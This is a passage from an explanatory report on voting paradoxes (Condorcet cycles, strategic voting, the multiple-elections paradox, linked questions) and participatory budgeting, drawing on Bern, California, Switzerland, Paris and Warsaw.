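To test the confusion theory, Bochsler examined results from 389 municipalities. In 354 of them the three results formed a consistent ranking, and adding up just those municipalities still produced the cycle. He also argues that confused people would contradict themselves in different ways and so largely cancel each other out. The municipal results are weaker evidence than they seem, because a town where the left or the right has a clear lead will have consistent totals even if some of its ballots are inconsistent. Only the individual ballots could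 settle whether confusion caused the cycle, and the canton has no published record of them.

Blank answers may also have affected the result. Nearly 5,000 more people skipped the last question than the first, perhaps because people who had backed parliament's plan and rejected the amendment thought the answer was obvious. But the extra blanks could have changed the result only if more than nine in ten came from supporters of parliament's plan, so they are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

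Some voters may sincerely have thought that a mixed system combined the faults of both, or distrusted a text that hadn't gone through parliament. Bochsler considers these possibilities and still finds strategy more plausible. His case is stronger for the parties than for the voters, many of whom may have followed the advice of a few party leaders who had done the calculation.

### How often cycles happen

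Bochsler's review found very few fully documented cycles. Most reported cases rest on polls or on guesses about what voters or legislators wanted. The political scientist William Riker relied on such cases, but Gerry Mackie later objected that many of the guesses were wrong. A summary of 37 studies from 1955 to 2009, quoted in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), concluded that the paradox "probably is not a widespread phenomenon".

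Ranked ballots give better evidence because they record each voter's order of preference. They can show whether there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head. If there is none, there is either a tie or a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked several large collections of ballots for Condorcet winners.

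| Votes | Number | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked-ballot elections in the US | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Polls on a free online voting site | 22,309 | about 26% |

Barbaro and Kurella reached a similar conclusion from surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. They turned people's ratings of parties or candidates into rankings and found one apparent cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election. The cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

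Cycles are rare in elections largely because most people disagree along one main line, such as left against right. Suppose a town is choosing between speed limits of 30, 40 and 50 km/h. People who want 30 or 50 usually have 40 as their second choice, so hardly anyone ranks it last. If the median voter wants 40, then 40 beats 50 with the votes of everyone who wants 40 or less, and beats 30 with the votes of everyone who wants 40 or more. Duncan Black proved that if everyone's preferences fit a single line in this way, there can't be a cycle.

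Real preferences fit this pattern only roughly, but a rough fit seems to be enough to make cycles rare. In the closest contest in Barbaro and Kurella's data, from the Netherlands in 2017, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. A cycle would have required both results to flip while D66 still beat the Greens. Only about 5% of respondents ranked the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 third, which is the one ranking that favours both reversals, so even these narrow results were unlikely to flip together. There were almost no cycles in the data, even though people's ratings in most of the elections reflected two or three separate lines of disagreement.

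These low rates may not apply to every consultation, as the online polls show. The polls with a Condorcet winner had an average of nine options and only 33 ballots, and many of the polls without one may have been ties. A Condorcet winner is also rarer when there are more options. In simulations with 15 voters, cited in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, one existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with 50. When people rank things other than parties, there may be no main line. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), only 37% of the rankings of cities had an outright Condorcet winner, though in another 28% an option was unbeaten but tied.

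Many questions in a frequent consultation would be more like ranking cities than choosing a party. If a town is choosing between three library sites, for instance, each neighbourhood may rank them by distance, and the sites may not lie in a line. There is too little evidence to say how often such policy questions produce cycles.

### What yes-or-no questions hide

A government can avoid seeing a cycle by offering only two options at a time. If Bern had asked only about parliament's plan, the cycle would still have existed, but Bern would have announced that 51.6% were in favour, and nobody would have known that most voters preferred something else. In *What do the people really want?*, written before the 2016 Brexit referendum, Portes warned that a choice between two options can force politicians to act against the majority's wishes.

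Britain met the problem again when it had to decide how to leave the EU. Kaye (2019), in *Deal > Remain > No-deal > Deal*, describes polls in which majorities seemed to prefer the government's deal to remaining, remaining to leaving without a deal, and leaving without a deal to the government's deal. He says the simplest way out is to cut the choice to two options, but that this is arguably also the most arbitrary, because somebody has to decide which option to drop. A VoxEU article about Parliament's Brexit votes likewise concluded that when preferences form a cycle, whoever controls the procedure has substantial power over the result.

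But separate polls can also create the appearance of a cycle. When Deltapoll asked people to rank all three Brexit options in a single survey, the government's deal beat both of the others. The apparent cycle may have come from differences in the polls' samples, dates and wording. A government that asks about A and B in March, B and C in June, and C and A in October could likewise mistake such differences for a cycle. It could also follow a real cycle, changing policy three times in a year with majority support each time and ending up with the policy it started with.

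### What changes with thousands of decisions

Even a 1% rate of cycles would leave 20 of 2,000 three-option decisions a year without a Condorcet winner. The rate could be much lower. Barbaro and Kurella also looked at every possible set of three parties or candidates and found cycles in 0.06% of them, which would mean about one decision a year. Both estimates assume that cycles are as common in policy questions as in elections, which nobody has established.

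The cycles that do occur may not matter much if they are close to ties. Todd and Volić found a cycle among three candidates in a 2021 Minneapolis council race. The majorities were 15, 73 and 225 votes, in a ward where roughly 10,000 people voted. Bern's majorities were also small. Whichever option wins in such a case, only a slim majority would have preferred a particular alternative.

Missing a Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others head to head, is probably a more common failure than not having one. *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections with ranked ballots. In another 52, there was one, but ranked-choice voting chose someone else, however many of each voter's rankings it counted. At that rate, ranked-choice voting would miss the Condorcet winner in about 90 of 2,000 decisions a year.

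Compromises are especially at risk of losing under ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. In Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022, the Republican Nick Begich would have beaten either of his rivals in a two-way race. He was many people's second choice but had the fewest first choices, so the count eliminated him first. A consultation that lets people pick only their favourite option can miss a popular compromise in the same way.

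Frequent consultation could also make strategic voting easier. Ana needed to know how Ben and Cleo would vote, and an online platform that shows running totals gives late voters similar information. A laboratory experiment in Amsterdam suggests that such information can increase strategic voting. Groups of 12 students voted 40 times on three options, and the researchers assigned preferences that often formed cycles. Each student earned 10 points if her first choice won and 1 point if her last choice did. When a second choice was worth 3 points, telling students how many people held each ranking raised the share of strategic votes from 5% to 17%. When it was worth 8 points, the share rose from 19% to 25%, but that increase may have been due to chance.

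Students whose favourite had the least support voted strategically more often than honestly. But the information also helped students coordinate. The option with the most first-choice support (after a tie-break where needed) won more than 93% of the votes when students had the information, and 72% to 88% when they didn't. Strategic voting therefore doesn't always produce a worse result, though this was tested in groups of 12 students and may not hold for a city.

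The number of polls held before a vote could change who wins. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) gives an example in which people may vote for as many of three candidates as they like, and everyone adjusts their vote after each poll. The result can alternate between the Condorcet winner and a candidate whom an absolute majority likes least, so the winner of the real vote depends on whether the number of polls before it was odd or even. Real voters wouldn't all adjust at once, but millions of AI proxies running on the same model might.

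An AI assistant could also do Ana's calculation for people who would never attempt it. For example, it could warn supporters of parliament's plan that an honest ranking will help the compromise to win. The Bern result suggests that a small share of voters following such advice could be enough. With the same percentages and only 2,000 voters, about a dozen people could have changed the winner. Any estimate of how much AI advice would increase strategic voting is a guess, because the Amsterdam students had information about each other but no adviser.

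AI predictions could help the agenda-setter too. An official who wants to exploit a cycle must first find one, which used to require expensive polling on every pair of options. If proxies can predict how people would rank any set of options, the official could search thousands of possible questions for cycles and order the votes to exploit them. Some of the predicted cycles would not exist, because the proxies make errors.

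Hiding running totals until voting closes is an easy precaution, though people could still learn how others are voting from polls or their AI assistants. Officials could measure the effect of seeing the totals by showing them to a random half of participants in an advisory consultation. If that half ranked the strongest rival to their favourite last much more often than the other half did, the totals probably encouraged strategic voting.

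### Ways to deal with a cycle

Asking people to rank all the options on one ballot is the best way to find out whether a cycle exists. It also prevents anyone from giving contradictory answers, so nobody could blame a result like Bern's on confusion. Ranking is quicker than comparing pairs when there are many options, because six options make 15 pairs and ten make 45. But it still takes effort, and it doesn't stop people from ranking a rival option last to hurt its chances.

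Officials should then publish the result for every pair of options, so that outsiders can see whether the winner beat every alternative and whether a different order of votes would have changed the outcome. If the rankings come from a sample, these results are less certain. Suppose Bern's ballots were the mixture Bochsler considers plausible, in which most rankings followed the left's or the right's advice. A random sample of 1,000 ballots would then show the cycle less than half the time and a clear winner the rest of the time. Barbaro and Kurella tested their results by drawing 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents. Officials could do the same and report how often each option won.

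Neither step determines which option should win. A binding vote needs a rule for that, and in Bern the choice of rule would have decided the outcome.

| Rule if there is a cycle | Winner in Bern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The reform that beats the status quo wins | Parliament's plan | Encourages supporters of a big reform to rank the compromise last |
| The status quo stays | Status quo | Gives people who want no change a reason to create a cycle |
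| Ignore the narrowest majority in the cycle | People's amendment | A few votes can change which majority is narrowest |
| The middle option wins | People's amendment | Somebody has to say which option is in the middle |

Ignoring the narrowest majority sets aside the result that the fewest voters would need to reverse. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) proposes a general version that drops the narrowest win in every cycle. It defends this rule with a weaker form of Arrow's requirement that the choice between two options depend only on people's views of those two. In Bern, the narrowest win was the status quo's over the people's amendment, so ignoring that win leaves the amendment unbeaten.

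More elaborate rules don't end the argument. Todd and Volić's method, BallotRank, accounts for the size of every win and loss. In the 16 American and Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner, it agreed with three established rules only six times. They consider the disagreement an advantage because their rule uses more information, but a losing side would see it as a reason to demand a different rule.

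Swiss federal votes use almost the same system as Bern when parliament answers a citizens' initiative with a counter-proposal. Voters compare each proposal with the current law and then say which they prefer if both pass, according to droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* (1976). Gersbach, Casado Noguerales and Schenk (2024) argue in *A Better Cycle-Breaker for Swiss Democracy?* that this system encourages strategic voting, and give the 2010 vote on deporting foreign criminals as an example. They propose that in a cycle the middle option, normally the counter-proposal, should win.

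Bern shows why this might work. If Bochsler is right, supporters of parliament's plan ranked the amendment last to create a cycle, because a cycle gave them their first choice. Under the proposed rule, the amendment would have won whether they created the cycle or voted honestly, so they would have had nothing to gain. Gersbach and colleagues prove more generally that when everyone votes honestly, no group of voters can get a result that all its members prefer by changing their votes together. They also show that other common rules for breaking cycles can't guarantee this.

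This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when voters may rank the options in any order. The new rule relies on the options having a recognisable middle, which is easy to find for speed limits or Bern's pay rises but not for three library sites. If officials could name the middle option after seeing the votes, they could choose the winner of any cycle, so they would have to name it on the ballot. Where there is no middle option, they would have to use another rule.

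People can also respond to a cycle by reconsidering the options. Kaye suggests letting representatives debate the matter, because discussion can lead people to agree on what the choice is about, which brings their preferences closer to fitting on a single line. Somebody might also find a new compromise that beats all the existing options. He warns that representatives may be as divided as the public, and that a new option might become part of the cycle.

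An advisory consultation can leave a cycle unresolved. Officials can report that no option beats all the others, and the minister then has to defend her choice on its merits rather than claim that the public demanded it. For a binding vote, the law should fix the rule for picking a winner before anyone drafts the options. A government in Bern's position that could choose the rule afterwards could have enacted either reform or kept the old law, and cited a majority for whichever it chose.

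## Making the answers to many questions fit together

A government can get a clear and fair result on every question and still end up with decisions that make no sense together. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives an example in which three roommates vote on three purchases for their flat, and each backs a different two.

| Roommate | Grill | Football table | Faster internet |
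|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mike | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pete | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

They buy all three, although nobody voted for that combination. This is the multiple-elections paradox, in which taking the winning answer to each question produces the combination that the fewest people voted for, or one tied for the fewest.

This might not matter if the roommates had plenty of money. But suppose they can afford only two of the purchases, and each would rather buy nothing than all three. By voting honestly on each item, they have chosen the package they all like least.

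### A result that nobody voted for

The best-known real case comes from Los Angeles County in November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker examined about 1.8 million ballots from the county and found that nobody had voted for the winning side on all 28. They call this "no great surprise", because 28 yes-or-no questions allow 2²⁸, or about 268 million, sets of answers. Even if every voter had given a different set, more than 99% of the possible sets would have had no votes. Between 7% and 16% of voters also left each proposition blank, and anyone who left even one blank could not match all 28 results.

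Suppose a voter has a 60% chance of being on the winning side of each proposition, independently of the others. Her chance of winning all 28 is about one in 1.6 million. With 100 questions, no country has enough voters to expect even one of them to win every time. The paradox is therefore almost certain to occur in a frequent consultation, so it is useless as a warning sign. Someone who wins on 20 questions out of 28 may be quite content.

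A small group of related questions is more informative. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker looked at three environmental measures from the same ballot, which would have raised money for redwood forests, water projects and parks. In the county they studied, the forest and park measures passed and the water measure failed. Only 5.9% of voters had chosen that combination, while 25.8% had voted for all three and 25.3% against all three. Brams and colleagues call the result a dubious compromise.

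The low figure doesn't show that people disliked the result. The result differs from the all-yes package only in the water measure, which 43.8% of voters opposed and 42.2% supported. So more voters preferred the result to the all-yes package, which had the most direct support, unless their views on water depended on what happened to the forests and parks. Brams and colleagues suspect that such dependence, which does the real harm when it is strong, was weak among the people who voted for all three measures or for none.

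### Answers that depend on one another

Someone has nonseparable preferences if what she wants on one question depends on the result of another. Brams and colleagues give the example of a voter who likes the idea of longer prison sentences but thinks the jails are already overcrowded. Her first choice is longer sentences and new prisons, followed by neither, then new prisons alone, and last longer sentences alone. If she votes yes to both, she may help bring about the result she likes least. She would need to know the result on prisons before she could vote sensibly on sentences.

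The textbook shows how a few voters like her can produce a bad result. A college has too many cars, and its students vote on whether to double the price of parking permits and whether to build a garage. The three roommates rank the four possible results as follows.

| Choice | Dave | Mike | Pete |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Dearer permits only | Garage only | Neither |
| Second | Garage only | Both | Garage only |
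| Third | Both | Dearer permits only | Dearer permits only |
| Last | Neither | Neither | Both |

If each votes for his first choice, only Dave votes for more expensive permits and only Mike votes for the garage. Both proposals fail, so the college does nothing, the last choice of two of the three voters. Any other package would beat doing nothing by two votes to one, and building only the garage would beat every alternative. More voters don't necessarily help. If 12,730 students shared Dave's ranking and another 12,730 shared Mike's, Pete's vote would still decide both questions, and the other 25,460 would get their last choice.

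*A Problem with Referendums* (Lacy and Niou, 2000) shows that majority voting on separate questions can fail in this way when some voters have nonseparable preferences. It can miss a package that would beat all the others and choose one that would lose to all of them. It can even choose a package that every voter ranks last, as the roommates did when they bought all three items. The paper also gives an example from a real vote on the internet, though one example can't show how common the problem is.

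Counting the possible rankings doesn't show this either, because people don't pick their rankings at random. There are 24 ways to rank the four possible results of two yes-or-no questions, and in only eight of them the voter wants the same answer to each question whatever the answer to the other. With three questions, Brams and colleagues find that this holds for only 384 of 40,320 rankings, or less than 1%. But most residents' views on library opening hours probably have nothing to do with their views on dog licences.

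Money is the most likely link between questions. *Cost-conscious voters in referendum elections* (Golenbiewski, Hodge and Moats, 2011) presents a mathematical model of voters who care about the total bill as well as the merits of each proposal. In all but the most extreme cases, these voters have nonseparable preferences, meaning that what they want on one proposal depends on the outcome of others. A person may support either of two bond issues but not both, because she fears that borrowing for both would damage the state's credit rating. In a consultation with hundreds of spending questions, many people would be in her position.

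She could try to guess the other results, but guessing well is difficult. Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, point out that a voter should consider only the situations in which her vote decides the question. If there are two bond issues, her vote on one matters only if everyone else is evenly split on it, and an even split is evidence of how they are voting on the other. Few people will reason like this about two questions, let alone two hundred.

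### When people accept the reasons but reject the conclusion

Results can also contradict each other when the questions are logically connected. Suppose three residents agree that their town should charge drivers to enter the centre only if traffic is bad enough to need action and a charge would reduce it.

| Resident | Is traffic bad enough? | Would a charge reduce it? | Should there be a charge? |
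|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| George | Yes | No | No |
| Hanna | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident's views are consistent, but majorities accept each of the two reasons for the charge and reject the charge itself. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. An official who sets the agenda can exploit the dilemma too, by asking about the reasons to get the charge approved or about the charge itself to get it rejected.

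When a policy depends on more claims, a majority can accept each one even though nobody supports the policy. For example, if a policy depends on three claims and a different third of the public rejects each one, two-thirds of people accept each claim, but nobody accepts all three.

An official could make this mistake innocently when AI interviews thousands of people and summarises what they believe. The summary might correctly report that most people think traffic is bad and that most think a charge would work. A minister or an AI system would be wrong to infer from those two majorities that most people want a charge. The simplest precaution is to ask people about the policy as well as the reasons, and to count how many individuals accept all the reasons.

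If the two methods give different answers, somebody has to decide which one counts. Following the majority on each reason gives the government an explanation for its decision, but it may lead to a policy that most people oppose. For a binding vote, the ballot should state which answer will decide the outcome.

### Conflicting mandates in California and Switzerland

The usual fear about real referendums is that people will vote for both higher spending and lower taxes. Kirchgässner (2015), in *Direct Democracy*, accepts that nobody can rule this out in theory. In the standard example, California voters passed Proposition 13 in 1978, which capped property taxes and made it harder for legislators to raise state taxes. Ten years later they passed Proposition 98, which guaranteed schools minimum funding.

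The economist John Matsusaka has estimated that initiatives lock in roughly a third of California's budget. Most of that is school funding, much of which legislators would probably have provided anyway. Kirchgässner also cites Matsusaka's finding that direct democracy tended to expand the activities of American states before the Second World War and to shrink them afterwards, so voters evidently don't always want more of everything. The two California votes don't prove that voters were inconsistent either, because the electorate had changed in ten years, and someone can want both low property taxes and well-funded schools if she expects cuts elsewhere. But together the two measures left legislators less room to balance the budget.

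When California voters approve two contradictory measures on the same day, the one with more yes votes prevails wherever they conflict. This rule doesn't help with Propositions 13 and 98, because voters passed them in different years and legislators can obey both, though doing so leaves less money for everything else.

Swiss voters have given conflicting instructions too. They accepted the free movement of people between Switzerland and the European Union in 2000, and its extension to Bulgaria and Romania in 2009. In February 2014, 50.3% of them voted to limit it. Parliament passed a law in 2016 that set no quotas but gave local jobseekers some priority in occupations with high unemployment. This preserved the agreement with the EU, but people who had voted for limits could fairly complain that they didn't get any.

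Switzerland's record on public finances looks good. In December 2001, 84.7% of voters approved a "debt brake", a constitutional limit on federal deficits that adjusts to the state of the economy. Public debt fell from a peak of 54.3% of GDP in 2003 to 36.3% in 2013, though Kirchgässner acknowledges that favourable economic conditions helped. He also reports that cantons with their own debt limits have significantly lower deficits and debt than those without.

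Most cantons also hold votes on large spending projects. In St. Gallen, for example, any new one-off project that costs more than 15 million francs must go to the voters, unless an existing law covers it. These votes can block spending but can't add to it, so they can't push spending over budget.

The German states take the opposite approach and ban popular votes on anything that affects the budget. Almost every decision costs money, so the ban removes a great deal from the public's control. It also hasn't guaranteed sound finances. Bremen and Saarland declared budget emergencies in 1992, while Kirchgässner knew of no Swiss canton that had done so. He gives much of the credit to the cantons' power to set their own taxes, because people who vote for a new road there know they may have to pay for it. German states have no comparable power. A city that consulted its residents on spending funded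 by national grants would probably have more trouble than a Swiss canton.

Switzerland also requires each initiative to deal with a single subject, so that nobody has to accept an unpopular proposal to get a popular one. Parliament can strike down an initiative that breaks this rule, as it did in 1995 with one that would have cut military spending and used the savings for peace policy and social security. The rule can therefore stop voters from saying where the money for a proposal should come from. It also gives legislators some power, since they judge what counts as one subject.

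### Finding the questions that belong together

Nobody can fix a conflict between two questions until somebody notices that they are connected. With 2,000 questions a year, there are nearly two million pairs. An AI system could search the drafts for proposals that affect the same street, law or budget and produce a short list for people to check. It would probably miss links that exist mainly in voters' minds, such as a feeling that the town has had enough building work for one year.

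Officials could test a suspected link between two questions on a sample of citizens. They would tell a random half that permit prices will double and the other half that they won't, then ask everyone about the garage. If support is 40% in one half and 60% in the other, the town shouldn't treat the two questions as separate. The test needs a few thousand answers per pair, so it is practical only for the pairs that matter most. Whoever chooses those pairs gains some power, because an official who likes the result of separate votes can leave a pair untested.

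### Voting on packages

The most direct remedy is to let people vote on whole packages. The students' options would be more expensive permits only, the garage only, both, or neither. If they ranked these as in the table, the garage alone would win under any rule that picks a package that beats each of the others.

The number of packages doubles with every question, so three questions make eight packages and ten make 1,024. Brams and colleagues think eight is about as many as people can be expected to rank. They suggest dividing a ballot like California's into ten groups of two or three related propositions, which would give voters about 60 to 90 options instead of 28 separate questions. Voters would have two or three times as much work, and officials would have to decide which questions go together.

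Letting people pick only one package would be easier but worse. In Los Angeles County, the all-yes package would have won with about a quarter of the vote, even though more people opposed its water measure than supported it. Brams and colleagues therefore prefer to let people rank the packages or approve as many as they like.

Even if everyone ranks every package, there may be no clear winner. The roommates each have a different favourite pair of purchases, and packages can form a majority cycle just as options on a single issue can. The prospects are better when the questions are linked mainly by cost. Golenbiewski and colleagues find that, in their model, there is always at least one package that no other package can beat if every package has a different total cost.

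Officials could instead bundle the proposals and ask the public for a single yes or no. Legislators often make such deals, with one group supporting another's project in return for help with its own. Kirchgässner points out that voters can't make binding deals, so a ready-made package is the closest they can get, and Swiss experience shows that such packages are hard to design and often fail. Offering a single package also gives officials the same take-it-or-leave-it power that officials in Oregon had over school budgets.

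### Voting in sequence

People get the information they lack if they vote on one question at a time and hear each result before the next vote. At the college, the vote on raising permit prices would come first and fail. Dave would then know that the choice was between the garage and nothing, so he would join Mike in voting for the garage, which would pass.

This works because the last vote is always a choice between two complete packages. The winner has beaten at least one other package, so it can't be the one that loses to all the others or everybody's last choice. The guarantee assumes that people vote honestly, and it no longer holds if the final round contains more than one question. In the textbook's example, three voters learn the result of the vote on the first of three proposals and then decide the other two together. Two of them end up with their last choice, whereas voting on all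 three proposals at once would have given them something better.

Frequent consultation helps here because it spreads the questions over the year, so people can see earlier results before they answer later questions. But the order of the questions can change the outcome, and the government usually chooses the order. An official who wants a tax cut could hold the vote on it in January, before residents learn in March which services it would put at risk. Asking linked questions one after another also takes time. If each of ten questions needs a month for briefing and voting, the last decision comes nine months after the first.

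A contingent ballot gets similar results in one sitting by asking what people would want in each case. The students would answer three questions instead of two: whether to raise permit prices, whether to build the garage if prices rise, and whether to build it if they don't. With three proposals a full contingent ballot has seven questions, and with ten it has 1,023. An AI interviewer could keep the ballot short by asking only about the links between proposals that a person says matter to her. An AI proxy could answer the rest, but its errors would be hard to spot, since most of the answers would concern situations that never arise.

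People could also change their votes as often as they liked for a week while watching the running totals. Dave would see both proposals failing and switch his support to the garage. In computer simulations, this method often gives better results than a single simultaneous vote and rarely gives worse ones, but according to the textbook, no real referendum is known to have used it. Running totals help people vote strategically, and citizens would have to keep checking the site.

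### Leaving the fitting together to legislators

Budget limits deal with one kind of conflict. A rule like the Swiss debt brake doesn't require voters to be consistent, but it forces someone, usually the government, to cut spending or raise taxes when their decisions cost too much. A ballot could reduce the government's power to choose between these by listing each proposal's cost and the tax or spending cut that would pay for it, though officials would still make the estimates. These measures wouldn't help a voter who wants longer prison sentences only if new prisons are built, because her problem isn't mainly about money.

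Legislators can handle a wider range of conflicts because they vote in sequence, amend proposals when circumstances change, and trade support on one bill for support on another. Referendums make these things harder, so Lacy and Niou conclude that referendums increase the number of people who take part in decisions but lower the quality of their participation.

The same oddity can also occur in legislatures. In 1993 the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. By Brams and colleagues' count, only 18% of members voted for both, while 36% supported only the trade agreement, 32% supported only the budget, and 14% opposed both. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the two bills had little to do with each other and each had a majority.

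If legislators are left to resolve conflicts between results, they can use a small inconsistency as an excuse to ignore a result they dislike. The law could require them to publish a list of the results they changed, with the conflict that made each change necessary. Citizens who disagreed could then collect signatures to force a vote on the revised package, much as the Swiss can to challenge a new law. This would spare voters most of the work, but perhaps only well-organised groups could collect enough signatures.

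### Letting people put more weight on some questions

Another complaint about separate votes is that they count a mild preference the same as a strong one. Casella and Sanchez (2022), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested two systems meant to correct this. With storable votes, everyone has an ordinary vote on each question and at least one bonus vote to add wherever they like. With quadratic voting, everyone has a budget of credits, and the number of credits needed on a question is the square of the number of votes cast. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100, so piling votes onto a single question uses up credits quickly.

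In May 2016 Casella and Sanchez recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot. They covered bilingual teaching, the reporting of undocumented immigrants, teachers' job security and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Participants said how they would vote and divided 100 points among the propositions by how important they considered each one. About half then received one bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which voting on fewer propositions gave each vote more weight.

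| Propositions voted on | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Neither storable votes nor quadratic voting changed the result on any of the four propositions. To see what might happen in similar electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 new samples from each group's respondents and tried four assumptions about how people would use their votes. On average, the side with fewer supporters won at least one proposition in 35% of the samples with storable votes and in 30% with quadratic voting.

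They judged the results by the points that people on the winning side had given each proposition. On a scale from 0% for deciding at random to 100% for the best possible set of results, storable votes averaged 85%, compared with 71% for majority voting in the same samples. Quadratic voting averaged 98%, compared with 94% for majority voting. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the simulations used respondents' actual choices, some samples had at least one minority victory. Among these, the overall result was worse than under majority voting in 28% of cases with storable votes and 36% with quadratic voting.

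The problem was partly that people didn't use their votes as the theory recommends. Under quadratic voting, 40% put all their weight on one proposition, though judging by their own points, only 24% should have. The bonus vote was easier to use well, and 74% of people gave it to the proposition they cared about most. The simulated electorates also had only about 300 voters each. A few votes can change a close result in a group that small, so minority victories might be much rarer in a whole state.

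Both systems require people to compare how important different questions are, which is more work than answering each one separately. They also don't solve the problem of linked questions. The theory behind them assumes that what someone wants on one question doesn't depend on the outcome of another, and Dave could cast a bonus vote and still not know whether the garage was going to pass.

Bonus votes could also give whoever sets the agenda a new way to get the result they want. Suppose 600 residents mildly support a car park and 400 strongly oppose it. If 50 supporters and 300 opponents add a bonus vote, the car park loses by 700 votes to 650. An official who wants it built could put the closure of a popular clinic on the same ballot. If 200 of those 300 opponents then spend their bonus votes on saving the clinic instead, the car park wins by 650 to 500. Giving people a separate bonus vote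 for each subject would prevent this, but only if somebody other than the official decided which questions belonged to which subject.

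## Dividing a public budget by vote

In participatory budgeting, people already choose among dozens or hundreds of items, and some cities have done this every year for a decade. It is the closest working example of frequent consultation in a democracy, although the sums are small. Polish law requires 66 cities to let residents decide at least 0.5% of municipal spending, according to Marczewska-Rytko's *Electronic Communication Tools in Participatory/Civic Budgeting* (2026). Paris promised 5% of its investment budget, or nearly €500 million for 2015–2020. New Yorkers allocated about $4 million in their 2026 vote.

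### What happens before the vote

Many proposals never reach the ballot. The table uses results from the City of Paris' *Les lauréats 2025* (2025), Radio Kraków's *Krakowianie wybrali znamy wyniki budżetu obywatelskiego 2025* (2025), the City of Toruń (2024) and the City of Lausanne (2025).

| City and year | Proposals | On the ballot | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2025 | 2,079 | 261 | 104 |
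| Kraków, 2025 | 1,152 | 737 | 185 |
| Toruń, 2024 | 192 | 143 | 49 |
| Lausanne, 2025 | 30 | 22 | 13 |

In Kraków, Toruń and Lausanne, between a quarter and just over a third of proposals dropped out before the vote. Paris merges many similar proposals, so counting only the projects on its ballot overstates how many proposals dropped out. The *Rapport relatif au budget participatif et son appropriation par les Parisiens* (2020), by the city's own Inspection générale de la Ville de Paris, reports that the 2019 ballot had 430 projects, equal to only 21% of the 2,084 proposals. Those projects combined 781 proposals, so about 37% survived in some form. One citywide project on cleanliness merged 21 proposals, and a merger that large can easily lose a detail that mattered to one of the proposers.

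Paris still does most of the narrowing of its list of budget proposals before anyone votes. In 2025, vetting and merging shortened the list by 1,818 proposals, and voters then rejected another 157.

Paris officials first check whether a project is legal, affordable and on city land, and whether it would need staff or upkeep later. City departments then spend about ten weeks estimating costs. A committee of politicians and neighbourhood representatives advises, but the mayor decides the final list. District town halls told the inspectors that they occasionally restore projects the central administration has rejected, including some on themes they support politically.

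Vetting can also help people who might otherwise lose out. In 2019, 35% of proposals for Paris's poorer neighbourhoods reached the ballot, compared with 18% elsewhere. The inspectors attribute the difference to the city's policy of including those areas. That aim is defensible, but another city could use the same power to favour its supporters, and nobody could detect this from the ballot paper. A right of appeal gives people who submit proposals some protection. Konstancin-Jeziorna, a small town near Warsaw, passed 21 of 32 proposals at vetting in 2026 and let the people who submitted the other 11 appeal, according to the town's *Budżet Obywatelski 2027* (2026).

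### Who votes, and whether they come back

Paris and Warsaw both held their first citywide votes in 2014, and participation then went in opposite directions.

| Year of vote | Voters in Paris | Voters in Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 40,745 | 166,893 |
| 2015 | 66,870 | 172,395 |
| 2016 | 92,808 | 128,406 |
| 2017 | 98,269 | 117,381 |
| 2018 | 127,880 | 89,807 |
| 2019 | 143,489 | 105,822 |

*Does Participatory Budgeting Still Matter When a Global Threat Emerges Next Door* (Romańczyk, 2025) reports that turnout in Warsaw's participatory budget vote fell from 10% in 2014 to 4.8% in 2023, even though the budget rose from 15 to 57 złoty per resident. By 2024 the number of voters had fallen to 75,657, less than half its peak.

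Online voting did not either. The share of Warsaw's voters who voted online rose from 72% in the first year to over 99%. In Paris, the number of online voters peaked in 2016 and then fell, while the number voting on paper rose from 16,743 in 2014 to 104,641 in 2019. In New York, 134,418 people voted in 2026, 91% of them on paper, according to the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *3.2 Winning Ideas* (2026). That was under 2% of the city's population, even though 81 community groups helped to get people to vote, as the commission's *3.0 Voting* (2026) reports.

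These cities differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that paper voting raises turnout, but in both Warsaw and Moscow, easy online voting wasn't enough to keep people taking part. Ballot boxes in the street need staff, and AI does little to reduce that cost.

Participation doesn't fade everywhere. Romańczyk found that turnout in Poland's six largest cities ranged from 4% to 26% between 2014 and 2023. It was usually highest soon after a local political upheaval, such as the failed attempt to recall Warsaw's mayor in 2013. Turnout fell in five of the six cities in 2022, when many residents were helping refugees from Ukraine. But Kraków's turnout rose from 10% to 12% in 2025, and Toruń had 30% more voters in 2024 than in 2023. Szumilas (2024) nevertheless sees participatory budgeting losing momentum, with fewer proposals and fewer voters. Most of these cities vote once a year, so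 fatigue of the kind frequent referendums cause is probably not the main reason for the decline.

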